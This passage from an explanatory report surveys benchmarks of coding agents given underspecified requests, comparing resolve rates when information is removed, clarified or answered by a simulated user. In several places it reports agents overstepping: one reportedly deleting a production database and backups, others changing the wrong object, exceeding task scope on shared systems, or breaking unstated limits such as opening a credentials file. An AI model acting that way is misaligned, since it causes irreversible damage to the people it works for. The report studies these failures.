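Outsiders can't investigate further because Cursor keeps the tasks private. This helps prevent contamination, but it also rules out the kind of audit that exposed faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI republishes the scores from Cursor's leaderboard but does not run the benchmark itself. Cursor also sells its own coding models, so it has an interest in how the benchmark ranks them.

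## Experiments that remove information from benchmark tasks

The short requests in recorded sessions come from different users with different projects. If an agent does worse on them than on SWE-bench's longer issues, the cause may be missing information or harder work. To separate the two, researchers keep the repository, the hidden tests and the gold patch fixed and vary only how much information the agent gets about the task.

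For the running club, one agent would read a request that includes the rule for ties, and another would read the same request without it. Both would edit the same website and be graded with the same tests. In the two-factor model, c is the same for both requests and r is 1 for the complete one, so dividing the pass rate without the rule by the pass rate with it estimates r.

The estimate depends on what the researchers remove. If they delete the name of a function that the tests call, agents fail because they lack a detail that nobody could infer. If they delete a condition, the result may be a clear request for something else. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a search for users aged 18 to 34, which becomes a search for all users when the ages are removed. They catch such cases by running agents on each shortened task. If every attempt fails in the same way, a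 language model judges whether the agents followed the shortened request. If so, the researchers discard the task.

### Rewriting issues as user requests

*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) rewrote benchmark issues as requests a user might type, using patterns from real developers' conversations with agents. *RealSWE* describes it as the closest earlier work but objects that its rewriting changes several properties of an issue at once. If a rewritten issue is shorter, more casual and missing a requirement, a lower score doesn't show which change caused the failures. Ambig-SWE also pairs complete issues with vague ones, but mainly to study how agents question a simulated user.

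The team behind *RealSWE*, at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, varied content and wording separately. It began by listing the kinds of information that GitHub's standard issue forms ask for:

- A bug report can contain the problem itself, the behaviour the user wanted instead, steps to reproduce the problem, details of the software environment, and anything else.
- A feature request can contain the feature, the motivation for it, and anything else.

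The team then took the first message of each session in an early version of SWE-chat and kept those that asked for new code or a bug fix. They removed more than half of these because the user hadn't written them. Most of the removed messages were plans written by Claude Code, which appear in the logs as if the user had typed them. The team compared the remaining 718 prompts with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, using GPT-5.4 to label both.

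In 88% of the real prompts, the user gave only the problem statement, or the problem statement and some miscellaneous details. The same was true of 7% of the benchmark problems. The table shows how often each other kind of information appeared:

| Information | Real prompts | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug reports: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% |
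| Bug reports: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug reports: anything else | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature requests: anything else | 29.6% | 53.4% |

The two groups also differed in tone. About 87% of the real prompts were casual, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

These figures count kinds of information, so they don't show that 88% of real requests are underspecified. For example, one request in the team's own benchmark is to make Django's `makemigrations --check` command exit without creating migrations, which hardly needs a separate statement of the desired behaviour and doesn't have one. The figures also cover only opening messages, and in CropChat's data, users often supply many of their requirements later.

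### The same task with less information

To build the benchmark, the team used GPT-5.4 to sort the sentences of each original issue into the categories above without rewriting them. The team could then remove any category from an issue that had text in all of them, but only 302 issues did. Another 101 issues, all bug reports, lacked only environment details, which the team copied from the task's software environment. A quality check removed 22 candidates, leaving 381 tasks, of which 192 were bug fixes and 189 were feature requests.

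GPT-5.4 then rewrote the sentences in the casual, confident and imperative style that was most common in the real prompts. It kept code, error messages and file paths unchanged. In the finished benchmark, agents get only the problem statement for 278 tasks, and they also get miscellaneous details for the other 103.

Seven models attempted every task three times with each version of the text, all using the same simple harness:

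| Model | Resolve rate, original text | Resolve rate, realistic text | Change in points, bug fixes | Change in points, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 | −0.5 |
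| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Scores fell by an average of 6.4 points, or 13.6% of the original score, so r is about 0.86 if the original text counts as complete. The average fall was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for features. The researchers' explanation is that a feature request already describes the behaviour the user wants, while a bug report may describe only what went wrong.

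MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but the evidence for this change is thin. Its average score went from 1.0 points below Qwen3.7 Plus's to 0.5 above. The team reports a statistically significant 3.7-point shift between the two models, but it picked out this one pair for the test and used a different measure, which counts a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded.

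### The value of each kind of information

The team also removed one kind of information after another, using the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models. For bug fixes, removing the miscellaneous details, the environment and the steps to reproduce lowered the resolve rate by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered it by another 8.0 points on average, and by at least 7.1 for every model.

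The desired behaviour was what the scikit-learn issue about the `copy` option lacked, and steps to reproduce the fault wouldn't have supplied it.

But some of the 8 points may have little to do with inference. At least 45% of the tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, whose requirements Deng and colleagues based on the hidden tests. *RealSWE* merges those requirements into the issue before sorting its sentences, so removing the desired behaviour may also remove an exact error message that a test requires. The published scores combine tasks from both sources, so they don't show how many of the 8 points this explains.

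For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered the resolve rate by 3.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest fall, 7.1 points, and the falls for the other three models were not statistically significant. Even for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the fall was only 2.6 points when the request also included miscellaneous details. The case for stating a motivation is therefore much weaker than the case for stating the desired behaviour.

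Writing style made little difference. When the researchers rewrote the complete issues casually without leaving anything out, the average score did not change for bug fixes and fell 1.8 points for features. None of the changes for individual models was statistically significant. A user can type carelessly without affecting the result much, as long as the message includes what the program should do.

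### Why the scores fell so little

The 6.4-point drop seems small given how much text the researchers removed. Agents may have recovered the missing information from the repository or remembered the solutions, or the short requests may still have contained most of what mattered.

#### Recovery from the repository

Pu and colleagues provide some evidence of recovery. They had a language model divide SWE-bench Pro descriptions into pieces and score each piece from 0 to 1 for how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it. They gave priority to pieces with a high value of

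$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

The researchers deleted one or two pieces from a description, then ran agents on the result several times. From these trials they chose 100 shortened tasks. Agents always failed 31 of them, had mixed results on 34, and reliably worked out the missing information in 35. Agents can therefore fill some gaps that a model had marked as important, but because the researchers selected this mix, it doesn't show how often agents can fill gaps in ordinary requests.

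Four models from late 2025 solved 69% to 79% of these 100 tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 87% to 96% of the original versions. The scores would be lower for a user who runs the agent once, because three attempts give it more chances to guess.

*SWE-sweep*, a benchmark from Meta, removes the bug report altogether. Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 4,068 bugs from 100 repositories. They kept only bugs that three language models agreed an agent could recognise from the repository, for example because the code contradicts its documentation. At least three of four human reviewers agreed with that judgment for 98% of the bugs in a sample of 50.

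The agent's only instruction is to find and fix as many bugs as it can. On a subset of 684 bugs, the researchers also tested agents with more information:

| Information given | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the bugs | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Text of the original issues | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Lines to change, one bug per run | 39.2% | 31.3% |
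| Issues and lines, one bug per run | 87.3% | 82.9% |

The jump from 4.8% to 75.3% mostly reflects how hard it is to search a large project for unknown faults. The last two rows are more useful for studying inference. In both, the agent knows which lines to change and handles one bug at a time, and the only difference is whether it gets the issue text. Without that text, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed fewer than half as many bugs (39.2% against 87.3%), although the repository contained evidence of the correct behaviour.

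Agents therefore recover part of a specification from the code, but much less than an issue would provide. The agents in *RealSWE* always had a problem statement, which probably explains most of their success. They searched only slightly more when they had less information. Six of the seven models took more steps, by 1.8% on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 took slightly fewer.

#### Memorised solutions

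SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both contain public code, and OpenAI's audit found that models could reproduce some of the fixes. An agent that remembers a fix needs only enough text to recognise the task.

*ParanoiaEval* (2026), which also uses pairs of nearly identical tasks, partly addresses the worry about memorisation. Both versions of a task share a repository, so memorising the repository cannot by itself make an agent behave differently on them. This supports the finding that less information lowers scores, but memorisation could still affect the size of the fall. If models remembered the answers to a quarter of the tasks and solved those with either text, a fall of 6.4 points overall would mean a fall of about 8.5 points on the rest.

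Newly written tasks would be a good check. *RealSWE* considered DeepSWE, but only 19 of its 113 tasks had all the required kinds of information. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of the 19 even with the original text, so removing information could not lower its score.

The bugs in *SWE-sweep* are public too, and models may have seen the later fixes in training. Any such exposure evidently helped them very little without a description of the bugs. Models may need a cue to recall a fix, and even a one-line problem statement could provide it.

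#### Clear source tasks

OpenAI's reviewers had already removed vague issues from SWE-bench Verified, and Deng and colleagues had added missing details to SWE-bench Pro. *RealSWE* then kept only issues with every kind of information. It checked whether this favoured easy tasks and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the selected tasks than on the rest (53.9% against 63.0%). But the selected issues may still be more clearly written, because somebody who fills in every part of a form probably also describes the problem well.

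The shortened requests also keep much of the original information. They average 1,417 characters, close to the average for real prompts. For SWE-bench Pro tasks, agents still receive the separate list of function names and inputs that the tests rely on. Many of the added requirements probably also remain in the feature requests, since those requirements describe the feature.

When Deng and colleagues removed both the requirements and the list of names in 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 lost about two thirds of their scores. Those models were older and ran in a different harness, but the difference from the 13.6% loss is still too large to dismiss. The size of the loss depends heavily on what the researchers remove, so the 6.4-point drop reflects only one particular kind of shortening.

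#### Models not tested

The results for the seven models in *RealSWE* do not suggest that stronger coding models handle short requests better. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest with the original text and lost 15% of that score when requests were short, while MiniMax M3 scored lowest and lost 12%. *RealSWE* did not test GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3, which led coding benchmarks at the time, so it is unknown whether the same is true of stronger models.

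### Ambiguous and missing information

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares requests that omit a detail with requests that state it ambiguously. It uses 48 tasks adapted from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench. Every task has a complete version and six others, each with the goal, context or constraints either missing or ambiguous.

One task is to count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the agent is told to produce a suitable summary. In the version with a missing goal, it is told which file to use but not what to produce. Besides a goal, a task can include context, such as which of several data sources is authoritative, and constraints, which limit what the agent may open or change.

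Five models ran in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the intended task and obeyed all the original constraints, including any that its instructions left out:

| Version | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
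| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

These drops are many times larger than those in *RealSWE*. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues edited the descriptions and outputs of the agent's tools as well as the request, so the agent often could not look up the missing information. They also removed the goal, which *RealSWE* always left in place.

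Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did in all three areas. For goals, much of this difference arose because agents stopped to ask a question and nobody replied. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete version. Success with a missing goal then rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, above the rate for an ambiguous goal. This estimate is generous because it assumes that one question would have gotten the agent all the information it lacked.

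Pu and colleagues noticed something similar when they replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file". Agents often made confident but wrong assumptions, whereas leaving a detail out entirely could prompt them to ask. A vague phrase may therefore be riskier for users than an obvious omission.

When constraints were missing, agents still completed the work about as often as before, but they broke the rules and seldom asked questions. None of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints succeeded. This result is hard to interpret because agents would score zero whether they all overlooked an obvious limit or nobody could have guessed it. In one task, the agent fails if it opens a restricted file of credentials, which many engineers would avoid without being told. As with Gabor's Git clone, giving people the same incomplete request would show whether they could infer the missing limit.

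#### Changes in ranking

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete information. Across the six incomplete versions, they came fourth and fifth of five, with 17.0% and 13.6%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash led with 24.8%. The two-factor model allows for such a reversal. Unanswered questions don't explain it, since the models ranked in the same order in the estimates with answers. The five-minute limit on each run may have contributed, because it penalises agents that investigate for longer.

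The harness also affected the results. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on the incomplete versions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A score for handling incomplete requests therefore reflects both the model and the harness. The study included no Claude or Gemini models.

### Actions on the wrong target

If a coding agent misreads a request for a function, the user can replace the faulty function. An agent with access to live systems can do more damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups.

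Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Every task in a family has the same environment and the same correct action. The instructions vary in three ways:

- The intended action has four levels of clarity.
- The target also has four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
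- The action affects either a contained system or a shared or production system.

This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. A program compares the system's state before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the right object, changed a wrong one, or did more than the task required.

The clarity of the target mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that changed a wrong object rose from 9.6% with the clearest target to 75.1% with the vaguest, and the share that did exactly the right thing fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. Making the intended action less clear had a weaker effect, raising the share that changed a wrong object from 31.9% to 50.4%.

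In runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong object or exceeded the task's scope 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and harness. Including runs where it took no action, the range is 27% to 46%. Vague instructions don't account for all of these errors, because agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted on a fully named target.

Unlike most of the gaps in *RealSWE*, the vaguest targets can't be resolved by searching the repository. If three branches fit the phrase "the old one", a search won't reveal which branch the user meant. These targets therefore test whether an agent recognises that it must ask. Agents still acted in roughly 60% of runs with the vaguest targets. They also acted almost as often on shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%).

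How often agents asked questions depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek V4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's Codex harness but in 10.5% with the open-source harness OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it.

All the agents could run commands without asking permission, so these rates don't predict how often accidents happen when a person approves each step. Apart from DeepSeek V4, the models were small or older, and the study doesn't show whether the strongest models guess as readily.

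## Diagnosing which unstated requirements agents miss

Experiments that shorten benchmark tasks measure how much worse agents perform when researchers remove information. They can't identify what the original request already left out, because nobody has listed those gaps. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) lists them for 163 tasks (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) from 31 Python and Java projects. It keeps the original issues, which average 301 words, and works out each issue's unstated requirements from the code change that resolved it.

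### Reconstructing the missing requirements

To decide what counts as a gap, the team interviewed ten experienced engineers at large technology companies. They asked what information the engineers need before they start, what they usually have to find out for themselves, and which omissions most often lead to wrong code. From the answers they drew up six categories and 57 sample questions with answers. The examples in this table are invented for the running club's website:

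| Category | Average per task | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | 1.21 | Does the new search cover race names as well as members? |
| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 | In what format does the mailing program expect the names? |
| Technical context | 0.72 | Must the page work in old browsers? |
| Business semantics | 0.60 | Does "member" include people who have left the club? |
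| Meaning of data structures | 0.54 | Does an empty phone field mean "none" or "unknown"? |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 | Which file do functions for handling names belong in? |

The average task has 4.53 of these implicit points, and none has more than eight. The team built the lists in four steps:

1. Agents running GPT-5.4 read the issue, the repository, the developers' discussion and the merged change. They look for information that a programmer needed but the issue leaves unclear, and write each item as a question and answer.
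2. Another agent writes an implementation plan from the same material. A coding agent follows each step of the plan, and an evaluator checks that the resulting code is equivalent to the matching part of the developers' patch. If it isn't, the step goes back for revision.
3. A validation agent checks every question and answer against the repository, the patch and the plan. It also looks for answers that give away how the developers wrote the code.
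4. Two members of the team review everything that remains.

### The OpenRefine example

In one issue, OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up tables of data, removes spaces from the start and end of values when it imports tab-separated files, even with the `trimStrings` option turned off. The same part of the code handles comma-separated files, and the issue doesn't specify whether the fix should affect them. The reference includes a question about this, with the answer that only tab-separated import should change.

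The plan is to find the tab-separated branch of the import code and turn off automatic trimming in the library that reads the files. The core of the developers' patch is two added lines that do this.

A careful engineer could infer the limit, since the issue mentions only one format and gives no reason to alter the other, but the tests may not enforce it. The website Rust Digger has a copy of OpenRefine's import tests, which may differ from the version in the benchmark. In that copy, the test named in the example runs on both formats and passes only if both keep the spaces. If comma-separated import already kept them, an agent could turn off trimming everywhere and still pass, missing a point on the list without harming the user.

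### What the failure percentages measure

Zhou and colleagues ran six models in each of three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), with two runs per task. The resolve rate averaged 31.5% and ranged from 17.8% for MiniMax M3 in Codex to 49.7% for Kimi K3 in OpenCode.

For each failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol read the task, the references and a shortened log of the agent's work, then assigned the failure to the first stage where the agent went wrong: understanding the requirements, planning, or writing the code. A separate label covers other causes, such as running out of time.

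Across 18 pairings of model and harness, requirement failures made up 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, planning failures 5.5% to 17.8%, and coding failures 7.4% to 37.4%. Requirement failures were the largest group for most pairings.

These are shares of all runs, including successful ones, so requirement failures make up a larger share of the failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code resolved 39.3% of its runs and failed on requirements in 40.5%, which is two thirds of its failures. In Codex, the same model resolved 40.5% and failed on requirements in 26.4%, or 44% of its failures. Across all pairings, 46.7% of runs failed at requirements or planning. Given the range for planning, requirement failures must account for 42% to 60% of all failures.

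The team describes this as a failure to recover implicit requirements, but the label "requirement understanding" also covers agents that misread a clearly stated requirement. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses finer error categories, which separate constraints the agent never noticed from those it noticed but misunderstood. An agent that never noticed a constraint may need to search the project more thoroughly, but more searching may not help one that misunderstood it.

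Choosing the earliest stage also overcounts requirement failures. Suppose an agent overlooks the tab-only limit in OpenRefine and then misspells a setting. If the tests accept changes to both formats, only the misspelling makes the run fail, but the rule still classifies the run as a requirement failure.

### Developers' choices in the references

A merged change contains all of its developers' decisions, including ones nobody asked for. Suppose a developer at the running club writes the function for the longest name with Python's `max`, which happens to return the first name in a tie. A model that compares the one-line request with this code could list "Which name should the function return in a tie?" as a missing requirement, with "the first" as the answer. The code supports this answer and the final program is consistent with it, so it could pass the validation steps even though the club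 secretary may never have cared about ties.

The risk is probably greatest for code structure and data structures, where developers often have several reasonable options. Agents also did badly in both categories. GPT-5.6 Sol checked which points on the list each log covered, and agents in Codex covered 42.0% of the points on structure and 41.9% of those on data. Claude Code's lowest figure was 54.2%, for structure. All three harnesses did best on functional intent. The low figures could come from poor inference, or from agents making different choices that a user would have accepted. The judge accepts alternative designs when it scores plans, but each question about a requirement has one reference answer.

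Other studies accept a requirement only if evidence outside the finished change supports it. Lieret and colleagues accept one if it is stated in the repository, such as in its documentation, or if violating it would cause a failure that is wrong in any program, such as unintentionally deleting a user's data. In *RepoMAS* (2026), three graduate students independently annotated all 270 tasks, and each requirement had to be supported by the task's context or be discoverable while the agent worked.

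*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a way to infer conventions from existing code and look for counterexamples. In Jinja, a library for generating web pages, several filters return a special "undefined" value when they have no input. The rest of the code shows that this isn't a rule for every filter that takes a sequence, so an agent writing a new one shouldn't assume it.

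Engineers who see only the issue and the old repository could check SWE-RPG's lists in a similar way, marking each point as recoverable from context, known only to the maintainers, or unimportant. Until someone does this, the 4.53 points per task are best treated as an upper estimate of how many an agent should have inferred from the issue and the code.

### A language model as the judge

GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same stage as human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled failed runs. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. High agreement also doesn't show that the references are correct, since a person and a model can both apply a faulty list correctly. Zhou and colleagues had people review every reference but left measuring agreement between reviewers to future work.

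Finding where a run went wrong is difficult even for people. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes human labels for individual steps as often ambiguous, and according to *TrajAudit* (2026), earlier methods based on language models worked very badly on coding logs. Those methods had to find the exact step, which is harder than choosing among four stages with a reference available. Visible symptoms give little help because they tend to appear late. In 1,184 failed runs examined in *Failure as a Process* (2026), the median decisive error came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16.

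In the planning results, agents in Claude Code covered 79.7% of the locations in the reference plans and agents in OpenCode covered 43.8%, yet the two harnesses had almost the same resolve rate (32.8% and 33.0%). Part of the difference in coverage may therefore reflect how much the agents wrote down. The same could be true of requirements, because an agent that handles a case correctly without mentioning it leaves less for the judge to find.

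*FALAT* (2026) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. By that standard, SWE-RPG has not shown that missed requirements caused the failures it attributes to them. Adding the missing answers to each issue and rerunning the agents would test whether they did.

### Treating the request as evidence

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison on their own tasks in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. They begin with an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

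The owner wants each order paid for once and has suggested a bad way to achieve it. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should treat such a request as evidence of the outcome the user wants, and weigh it with the evidence in the code and records. They call this ability outcome alignment. It requires a little more than filling most of the gaps discussed so far, because the user may not know about the missing requirement, or may be wrong about it. For example, asking the owner whether timed-out payments had gone through might not have helped.

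#### Evidence from SWE-chat

The group first had annotators read 100 recorded sessions from SWE-chat. In 56% of them, the opening message lacked requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added in those sessions, 52% could have been inferred before the user stated them. Annotators counted any evidence that had appeared by then, including errors in the agent's earlier work, so an agent could not necessarily have inferred half of them at the start.

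#### Tasks with five fixed requirements

Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks adapted from DeepSWE and 24 research tasks, such as designing a machine-learning experiment. Each task has five requirements, fixed before any agent starts. A program checks each one, so no model has to judge what the agent understood. If $r_i(x)$ is 1 when the finished work x meets requirement i and 0 when it doesn't, the outcome is

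$$U(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{5} r_i(x)$$

Success is 1 only if the program meets all five requirements. The benchmark also reports the share of requirements met, so a program that meets four gets 0 for success and a score of 80%.

Claude Opus 5 drafted each task, removing statements of the requirements from the project but leaving records or runnable examples from which an agent could infer them. Human experts then checked that every requirement was discoverable, that the evidence allowed only one behaviour and that no file revealed the answer. A task's opening request covers none of its five requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

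In one task, the owner wants a nightly check for services whose settings differ from the approved ones. He says that a change in the order of the settings shouldn't count. He doesn't mention that a problem lasting several nights should keep a single record, or that one that clears up and returns should get a new record. Printouts from earlier runs show both rules. Kimi K3 met three of the five requirements on its first attempt, including two it inferred from records of earlier runs. GPT-5.6 Sol met two on its first attempt and still met two after four attempts.

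#### Results

Agents had one attempt with the complete request and up to four with the incomplete one. After each failed attempt, a simulated owner described something that had gone wrong, such as duplicate records, without giving the rule behind it.

| Model | All five met, complete request | All five met, incomplete request, first attempt | By fourth attempt | Share of requirements met, incomplete request, first attempt |
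|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 82.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 55.3% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 41.6% |

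Success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the request was incomplete. On the software tasks alone, the average for these eight models fell from 89% to 23%. The loss looks larger because a task succeeds only if all five requirements are met; the share of individual requirements met fell by only 23 to 43 points.

In the two-factor model, dividing the second column of results by the first gives an r between 0.05 and 0.35. This is far below the 0.86 from *RealSWE*, mainly because TiGanEval deliberately withholds at least three of five requirements.

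Agents did infer some requirements. When Liu and colleagues told them to follow the request literally and add nothing, the share of requirements met at the first attempt fell by 16 to 34 percentage points. But requiring agents to investigate and write a plan before editing didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way.

The feedback rounds give the best evidence that coding ability was not the obstacle. When the owner reported a problem, agents met the underlying requirement on the next attempt in 45% of cases. In 40% of cases, they still had not met it after two more attempts. The same model had met 84% of these unmet requirements when given the complete request.

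The group also read 100 failed runs. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent's own test run printed the violation, but the agent changed nothing. In another 10, the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. In 24, the agent broke down, for example by repeating the same command, and most of the smallest models' failures were of this kind.

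Unlike SWE-RPG, TiGanEval doesn't depend on a merged change, but a model still chooses its requirements and reviewers approve them. For example, an old printout shows how a system used to treat a returning problem, but a sensible developer might still ask whether the owner wants to keep that behavior. Liu and colleagues report no trial in which developers attempted the incomplete requests.

### Agents that fail with the correct requirements

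In *Take It From Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that take over a project partway through, when its requirements are scattered across a long conversation. They built their reference lists of requirements only from the messages up to and including the new request, so the finished program could not influence the lists.

Six pairings of model and harness completed an average of 4.95% of 37 requests when given the full conversation and 8.11% when given the correct list of requirements instead, a difference of only seven successes in 222 runs. The modified projects nearly always built successfully (96%) and usually still met the older requirements (91%), but only 9% passed the tests for the new request.

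The missing requirements therefore explain little of the failure on these tasks, unlike in TiGanEval. The tasks may have been too hard for the agents, or the tests may have checked for details that the lists didn't contain. If the tests did, a diagnosis like SWE-RPG's could wrongly attribute failures to the agents' coding when the cause was requirements missing from the reference.

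## Benchmarks with a simulated user who answers questions

An agent that can't work out a requirement may still be able to ask about it, but SWE-bench and its successors provide no one to answer. Several newer benchmarks add a simulated user. The agent receives part of a request, and a program, usually another language model, has the rest and answers the agent's questions. In the running club's case, the agent would receive the one-line request for the longest name. The program playing the club secretary would have the rule that tied members share the prize, but would mention it only if the agent asked.

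These benchmarks score the finished code, the agent's questions or both. A low code score could mean that the agent asked too little, misunderstood the answers or made coding mistakes. A question score measures only how well the agent looks for missing requirements, so an agent can score well and still ignore the answers when it writes the code.

### Questions about short functions

For *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) rewrote the descriptions of all 164 HumanEval problems to make them ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. An inconsistent version of `longest`, for example, could have a rule to return the first tied string and an example that returns the last. The model under test could write code or ask questions. If it asked questions, a second model with access to the original description answered and rated them, and the ratings were used to calculate a Good Question Rate.

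Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, argue that such benchmarks can reward inefficient questioning, which wastes the user's time. They took 150 problems from HumanEval and 600 from LiveCodeBench, and had GPT-4o write three ambiguous versions of each:

- With a missing goal, the description keeps the context but omits what the program is for.
- With missing premises, it omits technical conditions, such as what to do with an empty list.
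- With ambiguous terminology, a vague word replaces a precise one.

Three senior software engineers reviewed the results, and the team discarded or rewrote about 12% of them. The simulated user is a fixed script with prepared replies for each task. Some replies are partial answers, and some introduce a new ambiguity. Because the replies are written in advance, no requirements are made up during a run, and every agent gets replies from the same set.

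The benchmark has three main measures. Let K be the key intentions behind a request and C the ones that the agent's questions cover. Let P be the missing premises and R the ones that the agent has clarified by the end of the conversation. Then key question coverage (KQC), missing premises recall (MPR) and average turns to clarify (ATC) are

$$\text{KQC} = \frac{|C|}{|K|} \qquad \text{MPR} = \frac{|R|}{|P|} \qquad \text{ATC} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} \text{turn}(p)$$

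Suppose the club secretary types "write a function that picks the winner from our list". The two key intentions are that the longest name wins and that only current members can win. The four missing premises concern ties, the order of tied names, an empty list and entries that aren't text. An agent asks in its first turn how to choose the winner and what to do about ties. It asks about an empty list in the second turn and the order of tied names in the third, then starts coding. It has covered one of the two intentions, so its KQC is 0.5. It has clarified three of the four premises, so its MPR is 0.75. It clarified those three in turns 1, 2 and 3, so its ATC is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.

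An agent that asked only about ties would have a better ATC, 1, because the average leaves out premises that the agent never clarified. ATC therefore makes sense only alongside MPR, and the benchmark has another measure that combines the two. Bundling questions also lowers ATC. Li, Wu and Chang want to discourage agents from asking ten vague questions when one precise question would do, but ATC counts turns, so ten questions in one message count the same as one. KQC doesn't penalize unnecessary questions either.

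GPT-5-Coder, a 2025 model, identified 66% of the missing premises in its first message and clarified 95% after follow-up questions. Its ATC was 1.49, compared with 2.40 for Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model. Across the 11 agents, performance in the first message correlated only weakly with performance over the whole conversation (r = 0.32).

### Ambig-SWE

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, applied the method to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They compared three conditions:

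- In the Full condition, the agent gets the original issue and can't ask questions.
- In the Hidden condition, it gets a short summary of the issue and can't ask questions.
- In the Interaction condition, it gets the same summary and must question a simulated user who has the original issue.

GPT-4o wrote the summaries and played the user. The simulated user could answer only from the issue and a list of the files that needed changing. If neither contained the answer, it replied that it didn't have that information.

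The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date. Every model resolved more tasks when it could ask questions, with gains of up to 74% relative to the Hidden condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. In the two-factor model, these fractions of the Full score are estimates of r when the agent can ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted only 100 of the tasks in the Hidden condition because its extensive code searches made the runs expensive.

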